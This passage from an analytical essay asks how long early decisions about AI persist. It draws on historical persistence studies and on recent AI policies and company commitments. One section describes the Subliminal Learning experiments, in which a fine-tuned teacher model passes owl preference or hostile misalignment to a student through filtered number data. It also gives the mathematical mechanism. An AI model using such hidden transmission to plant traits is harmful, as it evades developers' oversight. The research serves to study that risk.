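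In this model, the effect of pace depends on which side of the threshold a society is on. Suppose that confidence completes one circuit each year, when developers retrain their models. If each circuit multiplies an early echo by 1.1, the echo is 1.6 times as strong after five years and 45 times as strong after forty. If each circuit multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to 59 per cent of its original strength after five years and to about 1.5 per cent after forty. A gradual transition would deeply entrench the chance errors of the 2020s in the first case and almost erase them in the second. But as with draws from the urn, the effect depends on the number of circuits, and faster retraining could fit forty circuits into five years.

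Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in ordinary language, in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert whom the 100 consulted in each round, but it had no knowledge of its own and only summarised what they believed. A separate model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied and ended up bunched near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9. In one case the average began near the middle and finished at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

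The simulation shows that the loop can make participants converge when they defer to an authority and learn nothing new from the world. It isn't much evidence about people, because all 100 participants were copies of one model and may share a tendency to agree, and the instructions told them how far to trust the expert. Qiu and his co-authors acknowledge that their set-up is simplified and want future versions to also give participants fresh evidence.

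The researchers used WildChat to study real users. It is a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, held through an independent website over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity reflects how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. It ranges from 0 if all the concepts are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

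Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They also examined the three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model and for which they had enough data to compare. If newer models feed people's own opinions back to them, the trend should bend downwards at those dates. On the main measure it did all three times, although the result for the last GPT-3.5 update depended on the measure. A further analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users controlled for differences between users and for changes in their use over time. It found that updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

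Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version of a model differs in much more than the opinions it has absorbed. It may be better at certain tasks, for example, and so attract more conversations about them. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained the newer versions on these particular conversations, and they assume that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. The measure doesn't test the hypothesis directly either, since people who discuss fewer subjects don't necessarily agree more. A country that talks about nothing except a referendum can be evenly split on how to vote. The data don't show whether any belief became harder to change, and they come from models that developers have long since replaced.

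### What early systems leave behind

An early AI system can influence later ones without passing on any particular belief. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three hypothetical paths and argues that early changes affect who has power, what tools they have and how they think about AI, which in turn alters how later changes turn out.

On one path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with its main institutions largely intact. On another, AI first speeds up the whole economy by carrying out larger and larger tasks. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability, but many lose their jobs, a few become immensely rich, and different groups may be in power by the time AGI appears. On the third, AI first becomes part of how people find information,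 make decisions and coordinate. This could make them much better at handling what follows, or their own AI assistants could mislead them.

If there is a sudden breakthrough, a voting procedure adopted in 2026 might last almost unchanged until the handover. If AI first changes how people reason and coordinate, the procedure may be obsolete well before the handover, and Forethought advises giving lower priority to plans that rely on today's collective decision-making processes. A 2026 rule about AI assistants could matter more in that case, because assistants would help shape every later decision.

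Forethought suggests that people today could use this in two ways. They could try to change the order of events, for instance by speeding up coordination tools so that they arrive before superintelligence, or they could try to make the early changes go well. Early changes are easier to predict, and only people alive now can deal with them, while people living later can deal with later changes. Forethought offers the paths as illustrations, not forecasts, and is more confident that the order matters than about what it will be.

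An early decision could thus have lasting effects through its consequences, even after the decision itself stops mattering. Suppose a 2026 law requires AI assistants to show the sources for their claims. By 2040, assistants work so differently that the law no longer applies to anything. But by then, voters who could check what they were told have elected a different parliament than they otherwise would have, and that parliament has written the first rules for AI judges.

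The direction of such effects is hard to predict over a long chain. Suppose that each link has a 20 per cent chance of switching the effect between helping and harming. After one link, the law has an 80 per cent chance of pushing in the direction its supporters wanted. After four links, the chance is 56 per cent. If a gradual transition puts more links between the law and the handover, the law may still make a great difference to the outcome, but its supporters will have little better than even odds of predicting whether it will help or harm.

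## What has lasted through earlier periods of rapid change?

People often compare advanced AI with the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, because few other changes affected so much of human life. Garfinkel doubts that anyone alive when either began could have had much influence on its long-term effects. In his 2018 talk, he made this point about an Englishman in 1780, then extended it to people in the early days of steel, the wheel and electricity.

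One reply is that the Englishman could have tried to influence which countries led the world. Garfinkel answers that England's lead later faded, but this seems a little hasty, because a country's influence can outlast its lead. Courts in the United States, India and Nigeria use legal traditions that began in England, and pilots around the world speak English to air traffic controllers. But an Englishman in 1780 could hardly have planned any of this, and would have struggled to judge whether it would be good for people in 2000.

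*A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes work by the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that real wages stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation even though output per worker rose. A campaigner who won better pay for mill workers in 1800 would have spared them real misery. But wages later rose with productivity anyway, so it is hard to see what difference the campaign would make now.

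The best counterexample to Garfinkel is probably the campaign against slavery. A committee formed in London in 1787 to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 abolishing slavery in most of the empire. The campaigners could tell which direction was better, and their success has lasted for about two centuries. It is less clear whether that success was contingent. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition might well not have happened, whereas others think slavery would eventually have ended in industrial economies anyway. The campaigners also weren't trying to steer industrialisation. Someone in 1780 who wanted to affect the far future may have done better to work on a moral question than on the steam engine.

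The shift to farming is an even less encouraging example. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that it seems to have brought more hierarchy, more slavery, a sharper division of work between men and women, more disease and lower living standards. It was so slow that people probably didn't notice it. A gradual transition gives people time to adapt only if they can see what is changing. People in a country that publishes monthly employment figures would notice a forty-year transition, though they might still miss changes that nobody measures.

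At least one group has tried to set rules for a technology decades before its largest effects. In the 1970s, scientists met to agree on ethical standards for genetic engineering. Lempel's impression was that some of their norms had lasted and that people still treated them as the standard reference. He also thought that parts were out of date and didn't cover some experiments that many people consider dangerous. He wasn't sure how much the effort had helped.

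### The earlier transitions were slow

In a 2023 handbook chapter, *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel describes AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies usually end up transforming economies, armies and politics, but various frictions make this happen very gradually and at different times in different places. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the late productivity gains in American factories, mentioned earlier, to a new kind of factory organised around electric power, which firms adopted after the First World War.

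The delays may be getting shorter. According to the IMF article, productivity gains from information and communication technology came faster and were larger than the early gains from steam. Garfinkel also says that AI could be more than another general-purpose technology. If it replaces human labour in most domains, he thinks the closest parallels are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

The two closest analogues to the transition to advanced AI are the adoption of farming and industrialisation, and both took far longer than a few years. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industrialisation took several generations even in Britain. They therefore provide some evidence about gradual transitions but almost none about sudden ones. Evidence about sudden transitions has to come from smaller events, such as wars, revolutions and first contact between societies.

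### What survives along with the name?

Garfinkel considers the major religions the most prominent examples of lock-in, since choices made early in their history have carried forward for thousands of years. But a religion's name can survive without its founders' intentions, and some of its rules last much better than others. Muslims have made the pilgrimage to Mecca for nearly fourteen centuries, and a pilgrim from the year 700 would recognise most of the rites. Medieval church councils forbade Christians to lend money at interest, but churches now keep interest-bearing bank accounts. Perhaps the pilgrimage lasted because nobody's livelihood depended on ending it, whereas the ban on interest increasingly hindered trade as European economies grew. On this view, a rule's chance of surviving depends a lot on whether later economic change makes it expensive to keep.

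The historical examples are also subject to selection bias. Historians can study Christianity and Islam because they survived, but most sects in the ancient world died out. A person who joined a new sect in the year 50 in the hope of shaping the next two thousand years would probably have picked one that vanished.

Confucianism began as one of several competing philosophies in ancient China. The state that unified China in 221 BC favoured a rival school, and Confucianism gained lasting official support only under the next dynasty. Candidates for government posts then studied the Confucian classics for most of the imperial period, until the court abolished the civil service examinations in 1905. Communist leaders campaigned against Confucius in the 1970s, but in 2013 China began requiring adult children to visit their elderly parents often, a rule he might have approved of. Garfinkel told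 Lempel and colleagues that people now interpret Confucianism so differently that it's unclear how the old doctrine maps onto the present. He still guessed that Confucius would find some aspects of society closer to what he wanted than if his school had never caught on, which is a much weaker claim than that his programme locked in.

The US Constitution is a better case because its framers wrote down what they wanted. Garfinkel thinks they would be horrified by much of what they saw today, such as the power of the presidency, but pleased that the government still has separate branches, which was central to their design. Other provisions no longer do what they were meant to do, though their wording is unchanged. The framers expected members of the Electoral College to use their own judgement in choosing a president, but electors now almost always vote as they have pledged. Only Congress can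 declare war, but it last did so in 1942, and American soldiers have since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. The clauses protecting slavery worked as intended until the Civil War and an amendment ended them.

The intended effects of an institution can also outlast the institution itself. France's current constitution dates from 1958, but its preamble affirms the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, and French judges now treat that declaration as binding. The lifespans of French constitutions therefore understate how long the revolutionaries' work has lasted.

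### How long do constitutions live?

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) uses data on when national constitutions began and ended, and puts their mean lifespan since 1789 at only 17 years. Published descriptions of the same researchers' 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, disagree about the median. Cambridge University Press puts it at nine years, and the University of Illinois's Cline Center puts it at nineteen. Part of the gap could come from how one counts constitutions that are still in force, or one number may be a misprint.

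The choice of figure matters. The table assumes that a constitution faces the same risk every year.

| Figure used | Implied yearly risk | Survives 5 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 19 years | 0.036 | 83% | 23% |
| Mean of 17 years | 0.059 | 75% | 10% |
| Median of 9 years | 0.077 | 68% | 5% |

In even the most favourable row, a present-day constitution has less than a one-in-four chance of surviving a forty-year transition. That figure is for an average country, and some constitutions are far more durable than others. The Local, a news site, reports that 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100. If the risk were constant and the mean lifespan 17 years, we would expect only two or three to have done so, even if all 900 had been adopted at least a century ago. So if the 17-year mean is right, the risk isn't the same for all constitutions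 at all ages, and an old constitution, like the old laws discussed earlier, is more likely to last than a new one.

Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious executives as a principal threat to constitutions, and find that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. They find that a constitution tends to last longer if many people took part in adopting it, if it is easy to amend, and if it is detailed. The US Constitution is an exception. It has lasted even though it is short, very hard to amend, and written by a few dozen men behind closed doors, which makes it a bad model for anyone who wants to write something that lasts.

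Norway's constitution of 1814 fits the pattern better. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* argues that a constitution too rigid to adjust to the times will have to be replaced, and links endurance to easy amendment and to judicial review, which allows courts to reinterpret the text. Norway's constitution survived partly because some of its contents were removed, including a clause barring Jews from entering the country, which parliament repealed in 1851.

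However, amending Norway's constitution takes time. A member of parliament has to propose an amendment soon after one general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next. If an upheaval began and ended within three years, Norway might not be able to amend its constitution in response until the upheaval was over. Features that help a constitution last through slow change may do little for it in a sudden transition.

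### Antisemitism in German towns

Values don't have clear start and end dates as constitutions do, so researchers have to look for traces of them. The study most relevant to pace is *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by the economists Voigtländer and Voth. During the Black Death of 1348–50, many Germans accused Jews of poisoning wells, and in many towns, though not all, they murdered the Jewish inhabitants. Voigtländer and Voth used these massacres as a sign of how antisemitic each town was and compared them with events almost 600 years later, when hostility to Jews rose across Germany after the First World War. Their main sample contains 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods.

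| Measure | Towns with no pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogue attacked in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

The first row looks the most dramatic but rests on the fewest cases, comparing 19 of 232 towns with one of 88. One more pogrom among the 88 would have halved the ratio. Most towns with a medieval pogrom also had none in the 1920s, so the earlier violence made later violence more likely but far from certain. But all five measures point the same way, and there is some evidence from the centuries in between. About 6 per cent of the towns with medieval pogroms took part in anti-Jewish riots in 1819, compared with about 1 per cent of the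 others.

Voigtländer and Voth then looked for places where the link was weaker. They combined their modern measures into one index. Outside the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading cities, places that had a medieval pogrom scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on this index. Inside the league, the link was essentially zero. It was also weaker in southern cities with features that favoured trade, such as market rights or a navigable river.

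The link was weaker in cities that grew faster, and growth is a rough measure of how much a town changed. In 110 cities with population figures going back to 1750, the link was about 0.69 for a city whose growth was one standard deviation below average, about 0.26 (not statistically distinguishable from zero) at average growth, and slightly negative at one standard deviation above. Voigtländer and Voth think immigration is a likely reason. Most towns in the study were small, few outsiders moved in, and children grew up among people who shared their parents' prejudices. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a massacre that took place in 1337 every year until 1968.

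If so, newcomers diluted the old attitude, and the descendants of the original inhabitants may not have changed their minds. Fast-growing cities could also have differed from slow-growing ones in other ways that the data don't capture. Even if the hatred persisted for six centuries, this doesn't show that anybody had leverage over the result, because nobody in 1349 was making a decision meant to influence the elections of 1928.

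### Changeable climates and attachment to tradition

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) asked more generally whether people care less about tradition if their ancestors' environment kept changing. In their model, each new generation chooses between two ways of acting, only one of which suits the current environment. Traditionalists copy someone from the previous generation, which takes no effort, while the rest make an effort to find out which way works.

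Copying can be very useful. Cooks in much of Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which prevents a disease called pellagra, and they did so long before anyone knew why. But copying goes wrong when the environment has changed since someone last checked. Let *b* be the benefit of acting correctly, *c* the cost of finding out, and *s* the chance of a shock in each generation, after which either action is equally likely to be right. A wrong choice costs *b*. As long as *s* is below *c*/*b*, the share of traditionalists settles at

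share = (*c* − *sb*) / (*c*(1 − *s*)).

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, traditionalists make up 89 per cent of a society when the chance of a shock is 10 per cent and a third when it is 40 per cent, and they die out when it is 50 per cent. Societies with fewer traditionalists also adopt the right action sooner after a shock.

To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used temperature reconstructions for the years 500 to 1900, divided into seventy 20-year generations. They measured how much the average temperature varied from one generation to the next where each ethnic group's ancestors lived, then compared this with survey answers about the importance of tradition. Across 74 countries, a variability one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings of tradition 0.36 standard deviations lower. When they compared people from different ethnic groups within the same country, in a sample of about 112,000,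 the difference was only 0.05 standard deviations.

The study also found that particular habits lasted better where ancestral climates had been more stable. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a difference of one percentage point in women's share of the workforce in 1970 predicted a difference of about two-thirds of a point in 2012. In the country with the most variable climate, it predicted roughly no difference. Indigenous groups in North America whose ancestral lands had more variable weather were less likely to still speak their own languages.

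Later work weakens the individual-level result, which was already small. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the published description of those regressions with the code and found several major inconsistencies. A correction fixed some, but the rest affected a substantial portion of the observations. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text, the relationship became "more nuanced". The comparisons between countries don't depend on that code, but the 74 countries differ in many ways besides their climate.

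### Neighbouring places are not independent evidence

The economist Morgan Kelly raised a broader objection in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else. Studies of persistence often treat each place as a separate piece of evidence, which can make a coincidence look like a strong result.

Suppose a researcher has 100 towns in five regions, and the twenty towns in each region are practically identical. The researcher effectively has five observations, so the true margin of error is about four and a half times the one calculated by treating all 100 towns as independent. A result that seemed overwhelming might then be no better than chance. Kelly replaced the historical variable in published studies with artificial data that varied smoothly across the map but had no historical meaning. This noise often predicted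 the modern outcome at least as well as the original variable.

Researchers can respond by comparing near neighbours, since a pattern that varies smoothly across a country can't easily explain a sharp difference between adjacent towns. Voigtländer and Voth had already done this, matching each town that had a medieval pogrom with the nearest towns that had none, typically about twenty miles away. The rate of pogroms in the 1920s differed by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than in their ordinary regression. This strengthens the main finding quite a lot, but it does less for the result on growth, which comes from a separate comparison of only 110 cities.

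Giuliano and Nunn's study is more vulnerable to this problem. The squares in their world temperature data are about 555 kilometres wide at the equator, so neighbouring peoples often share the same figure. They tried to deal with this by using much finer data for North America and by comparing people of different ancestry who live in the same country or city. These comparisons rule out differences in where people live now, but groups whose ancestors lived near each other may still share a history unrelated to the weather.

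### The calendar or the amount of change?

In the survival formula, the exponent *p* describes how strongly erosion responds to the speed of change. If *p* is 0, only the number of years matters. The German towns are evidence against this, because nearly six centuries passed in all of them, yet the old attitude seems to have faded much more where more people moved in. In the slow-growing towns, some of the difference remained after about twenty-three generations. If each generation had had even a 10 per cent chance of dropping the attitude for good, only 9 per cent of towns would have kept it. So the replacement of old people by young ones may not erode values much when little else is changing.

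This undermines the simplest argument that a sudden transition preserves more, which was that fewer years leave less time for erosion. But a sudden transition preserves less only if *p* is above 1, and we can't tell from either study whether it is, because both compare places that went through different amounts of change in the same number of years. The right test would compare places that went through the same amount of change at different speeds. In principle one could also check whether twice as much change causes more than twice as much erosion, but nobody has a way to measure whether one town changed twice as much as another.

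A few cases suggest that change is especially destructive when it is compressed into a short time. Giuliano and Nunn mention the village of Peri on the island of Manus and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, both of which abandoned their traditional practices for European ones within a single generation. Constitutions are also more likely to end during crises. But anthropologists remember Peri and Tikopia because the change was so dramatic, so these cases may not be typical, and a crisis may merely end a constitution that was already failing.

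Decisions made during an upheaval can also last a long time. American officials drafted Japan's post-war constitution in about a week in February 1946. It replaced the old constitution the following year, and the Japanese did not amend it in its first 75 years. But the meaning of its most famous clause started to shift within a decade. The clause says that Japan will never maintain armed forces, yet Japan has had a well-equipped military since 1954.

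### How far can mortal societies guide us?

All of this evidence comes from societies in which people are born, learn from their elders and die. In Giuliano and Nunn's model, each person makes one choice for life, and change happens only as generations replace each other. Voigtländer and Voth's explanation depends on parents and neighbours passing on a prejudice. After the handover, AI systems that are never replaced could apply the same rules for centuries, so erosion might be far slower than anything in the historical record. It might also be faster, since a single update can change software everywhere at once.

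The record is more useful for the years before the handover, when people still hold most of the power and still raise children. A law from 2026 has to survive those years first. Even then, AI could change how people treat tradition. In Giuliano and Nunn's model, the share of traditionalists depends on how hard it is to find out what works, and AI advisers might make that very easy. With a 10 per cent chance of a shock, lowering the model's cost parameter from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the share from 89 to 56 per cent, and at 0.1 it falls to zero. People might then drop inherited rules quickly even if the world was changing no faster than before. If they trusted the advisers without checking, they could also end up copying AI as faithfully as their ancestors copied their elders.

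## How long have decisions about AI lasted so far?

Governments and companies made most of their rules for advanced AI after 2022, so these rules are less than four years old. They are still useful as small tests of persistence, because AI changed quickly during those years. The table shows where six decisions stood in December 2026.

| Decision | Start | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
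| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | AI officers and risk checks in federal agencies; a testing body with a new name |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic widened an exception on 15 October 2024 and dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 | Existing safeguards; narrower promises to delay |
| OpenAI's non-profit structure | December 2015 | OpenAI added a company with capped profits in March 2019 and removed the cap on 28 October 2025 | The non-profit's formal control |
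| EU AI Act | 1 August 2024 | A new law postponed its "high-risk" duties on 27 July 2026 | The Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Legislators amended it in early 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Nothing yet | Too early to tell |

### The executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to GAO, the US government's auditor. The order also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

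Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. It was one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), most of which had nothing to do with AI. The order ended because of an election that would have taken place on the same day however fast AI had progressed.

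Trump also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order, and a lot of it survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) describes two memos that the White House budget office issued that April. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, a post Biden had created, and list their uses of AI. The memos merged two of Biden's categories of sensitive AI into one, "high-impact AI", which agencies still had to test before use and monitor afterwards. But the memos also moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026 and dropped AI in election infrastructure from the list of examples.

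Biden's order may be only part of the reason for this. Trump's first administration had already set out similar principles and told agencies to keep such lists, so a different president in 2021 might have ended up with some of the same rules.

Other parts survived with a different purpose. The Biden administration set up a council of chief AI officers to coordinate how agencies governed AI. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) describes the Trump administration as focused on getting agencies to adopt AI faster. The AI Safety Institute, founded shortly after the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a plan announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which still expected it to help companies test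 their systems (NIST, 2025), although the reason for the testing had changed.

The order's threshold also outlasted it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires leading AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to define which models it covers. New York's RAISE Act does too.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

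Anthropic weakened the promise before ending it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception that originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. In March 2025, two months before activating the safeguards for its third safety level, Anthropic dropped a related promise to define the fourth level before training models that needed the third.

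Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping the pause promise in February 2026. A company that paused alone might fall behind less careful ones, and governments had been slow to act. The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests couldn't show whether the models were dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could be finished. This last problem depends on pace, since slower progress would have given the studies time to produce a usable answer.

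Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the policy also says that the company will delay development in some circumstances. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must first make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it might never apply in a close race.

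The original policy also influenced people outside the company. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and they say these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Laws could therefore preserve the practice of publishing a safety framework even if Anthropic abandoned it.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted to slow it down. Anthropic's actions were close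 to what it had promised in 2023 and later stopped promising, but nothing in these reports suggests that the 2023 promise caused the pause.

### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was founded as a non-profit in December 2015. In March 2019 it created a company, controlled by the non-profit, to raise money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In December 2024 it announced a plan for the non-profit to own shares in the business but no longer control it. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it dropped the proposal to end the non-profit's control. In October 2025 it removed the cap on returns, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

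OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and that choice seems to have constrained later ones. State officials supervise charities, so the founders unintentionally gave those officials some influence over a company that would later be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An ordinary start-up would not have had to discuss its decisions with them.

Formal control may give the non-profit little power in practice, though. In November 2023 its board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The non-profit could still control OpenAI on paper in 2050 without ever overruling its management again.

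### Laws that have hardly started

The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI began to apply in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Six days before then, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law postponed the duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The law also added new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

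Most of the Act has therefore survived, and in some respects it has grown. But how much a sixteen-month postponement matters depends on the pace of the transition. It would take up 44 per cent of a three-year transition, but only about 3 per cent of a forty-year one.

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced models, changed before it applied to anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite parts of it, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six technology companies agreed with Trump to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. By December 2026 it was about two months old, too new for its survival or its lack of visible effect to mean much.

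The EU postponed its high-risk duties days before they would have applied, New York weakened its law before it took effect, and Anthropic said that it was restructuring its policy before its models reached the higher safety levels. A rule that doesn't yet burden anyone has few determined opponents, so its survival before it takes effect may be weak evidence of how long it will last afterwards.

### Do technical choices last longer?

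The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, has lasted longer than any of the AI laws in the table. Most large language models still use some version of it. But the transformer doesn't determine a model's values, and developers would replace it as soon as they found something clearly better.

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they revise these often. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and had revised it five times by the end of 2025, or about once every four months. Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude in May 2023, a list of principles borrowed partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced this with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind its principles. The number of revisions doesn't show which company's values are more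 stable, since one complete rewrite can change more than five small revisions do. OpenAI has kept the rule that its own instructions take priority over those of developers who build on its models, and that developers' instructions take priority over users'. This order of authority may be harder to change than any particular instruction, because everything else in the document depends on it.

A trait might also last without anyone writing it down. Developers often train a new model on text produced by an older one, and Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can pass on traits the text never mentions. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a list in the right format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of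 the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told to love owls did not have this effect.

They also trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. They then trained a student on that teacher's numbers, after removing those with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave hostile or dangerous answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students in the control groups.

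The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A simplified version of the authors' mathematical argument shows why. Let the base model have weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and let the teacher's weights be θ + *d*, where *d* is a small change that makes it love owls. On any set of examples, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Suppose the student also starts at θ and learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first step is

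*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the examples are numbers, poems or computer code. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

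It isn't clear how often models pass on traits through subliminal learning outside experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It notes that other researchers have found the effect in one of Google's open models, and that OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for outside customers. If LoRA is responsible, companies that retrain all of a model's weights may not pass on traits in this way.

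Even if hidden traits do pass from one model to the next, the inheritance should break whenever a company builds a new base model from scratch. If companies did that once a year, a hidden trait from 2026 would face three such breaks in a three-year transition and forty in a forty-year one. Openly expressed opinions could still pass to new base models, which learn from text that older models wrote. Developers could also deliberately train a trait in again, but then it would have lasted because people kept choosing it.

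### Why these cases don't give an erosion rate

The older cases give only a crude estimate of the yearly rate at which decisions about AI end. The executive order lasted about 1.2 years, the pause promise 2.4, OpenAI's profit cap 6.6 and the EU's original high-risk timetable 2.0. That is four endings in 12.2 years, or about 0.33 a year. At that rate, a new decision would have a 19 per cent chance of surviving a five-year transition and practically no chance of surviving a forty-year one.

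But the same histories can give a very different answer if we instead count chief AI officers in federal agencies, Anthropic's practice of having a published safety policy, the non-profit's control of OpenAI and the AI Act as a whole. By December 2026 these had lasted about 3.1, 3.2, 11.0 and 2.3 years, or 19.6 years in total, and none had ended. The simplest estimate of the rate at which they end is then zero. Relying on that estimate would be far too confident, because a true rate of 0.15 a year would still produce no endings in 19.6 years about 5 per cent of the time.

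Both lists are correct. The first covers specific commitments and the second covers broader arrangements, and the people who made these decisions probably cared about some of both. Calculating an erosion rate requires first deciding what had to survive, and with only four cases, that choice determines almost the whole result.

Even with better definitions, the way the cases were chosen would still be a problem. The executive order and the pause promise are well known partly because they ended, and journalists rarely report that a rule is still in force. For example, EU law has restricted decisions about people based solely on automated processing since 1995, and the General Data Protection Regulation kept that rule when it took effect in 2018. Adding the rule to the first list would more than triple the years of survival without adding an ending, which would cut the rate from 0.33 to about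 0.09.

These cases aren't independent evidence. Anthropic partly blamed its change of policy on an anti-regulatory political climate, which also helped to end Biden's order. A different result in the 2024 election might have saved the order, and conceivably Anthropic's promise as well.

Counting the decisions that have ended also leaves out effects that outlast them. After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, AI officers stayed in their jobs, agencies still had to run tests, and two states wrote the order's threshold into law. Nobody knows how many of these effects will last until the handover, or how many would have happened without the order.

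## How fast is AI taking over economic and political work?

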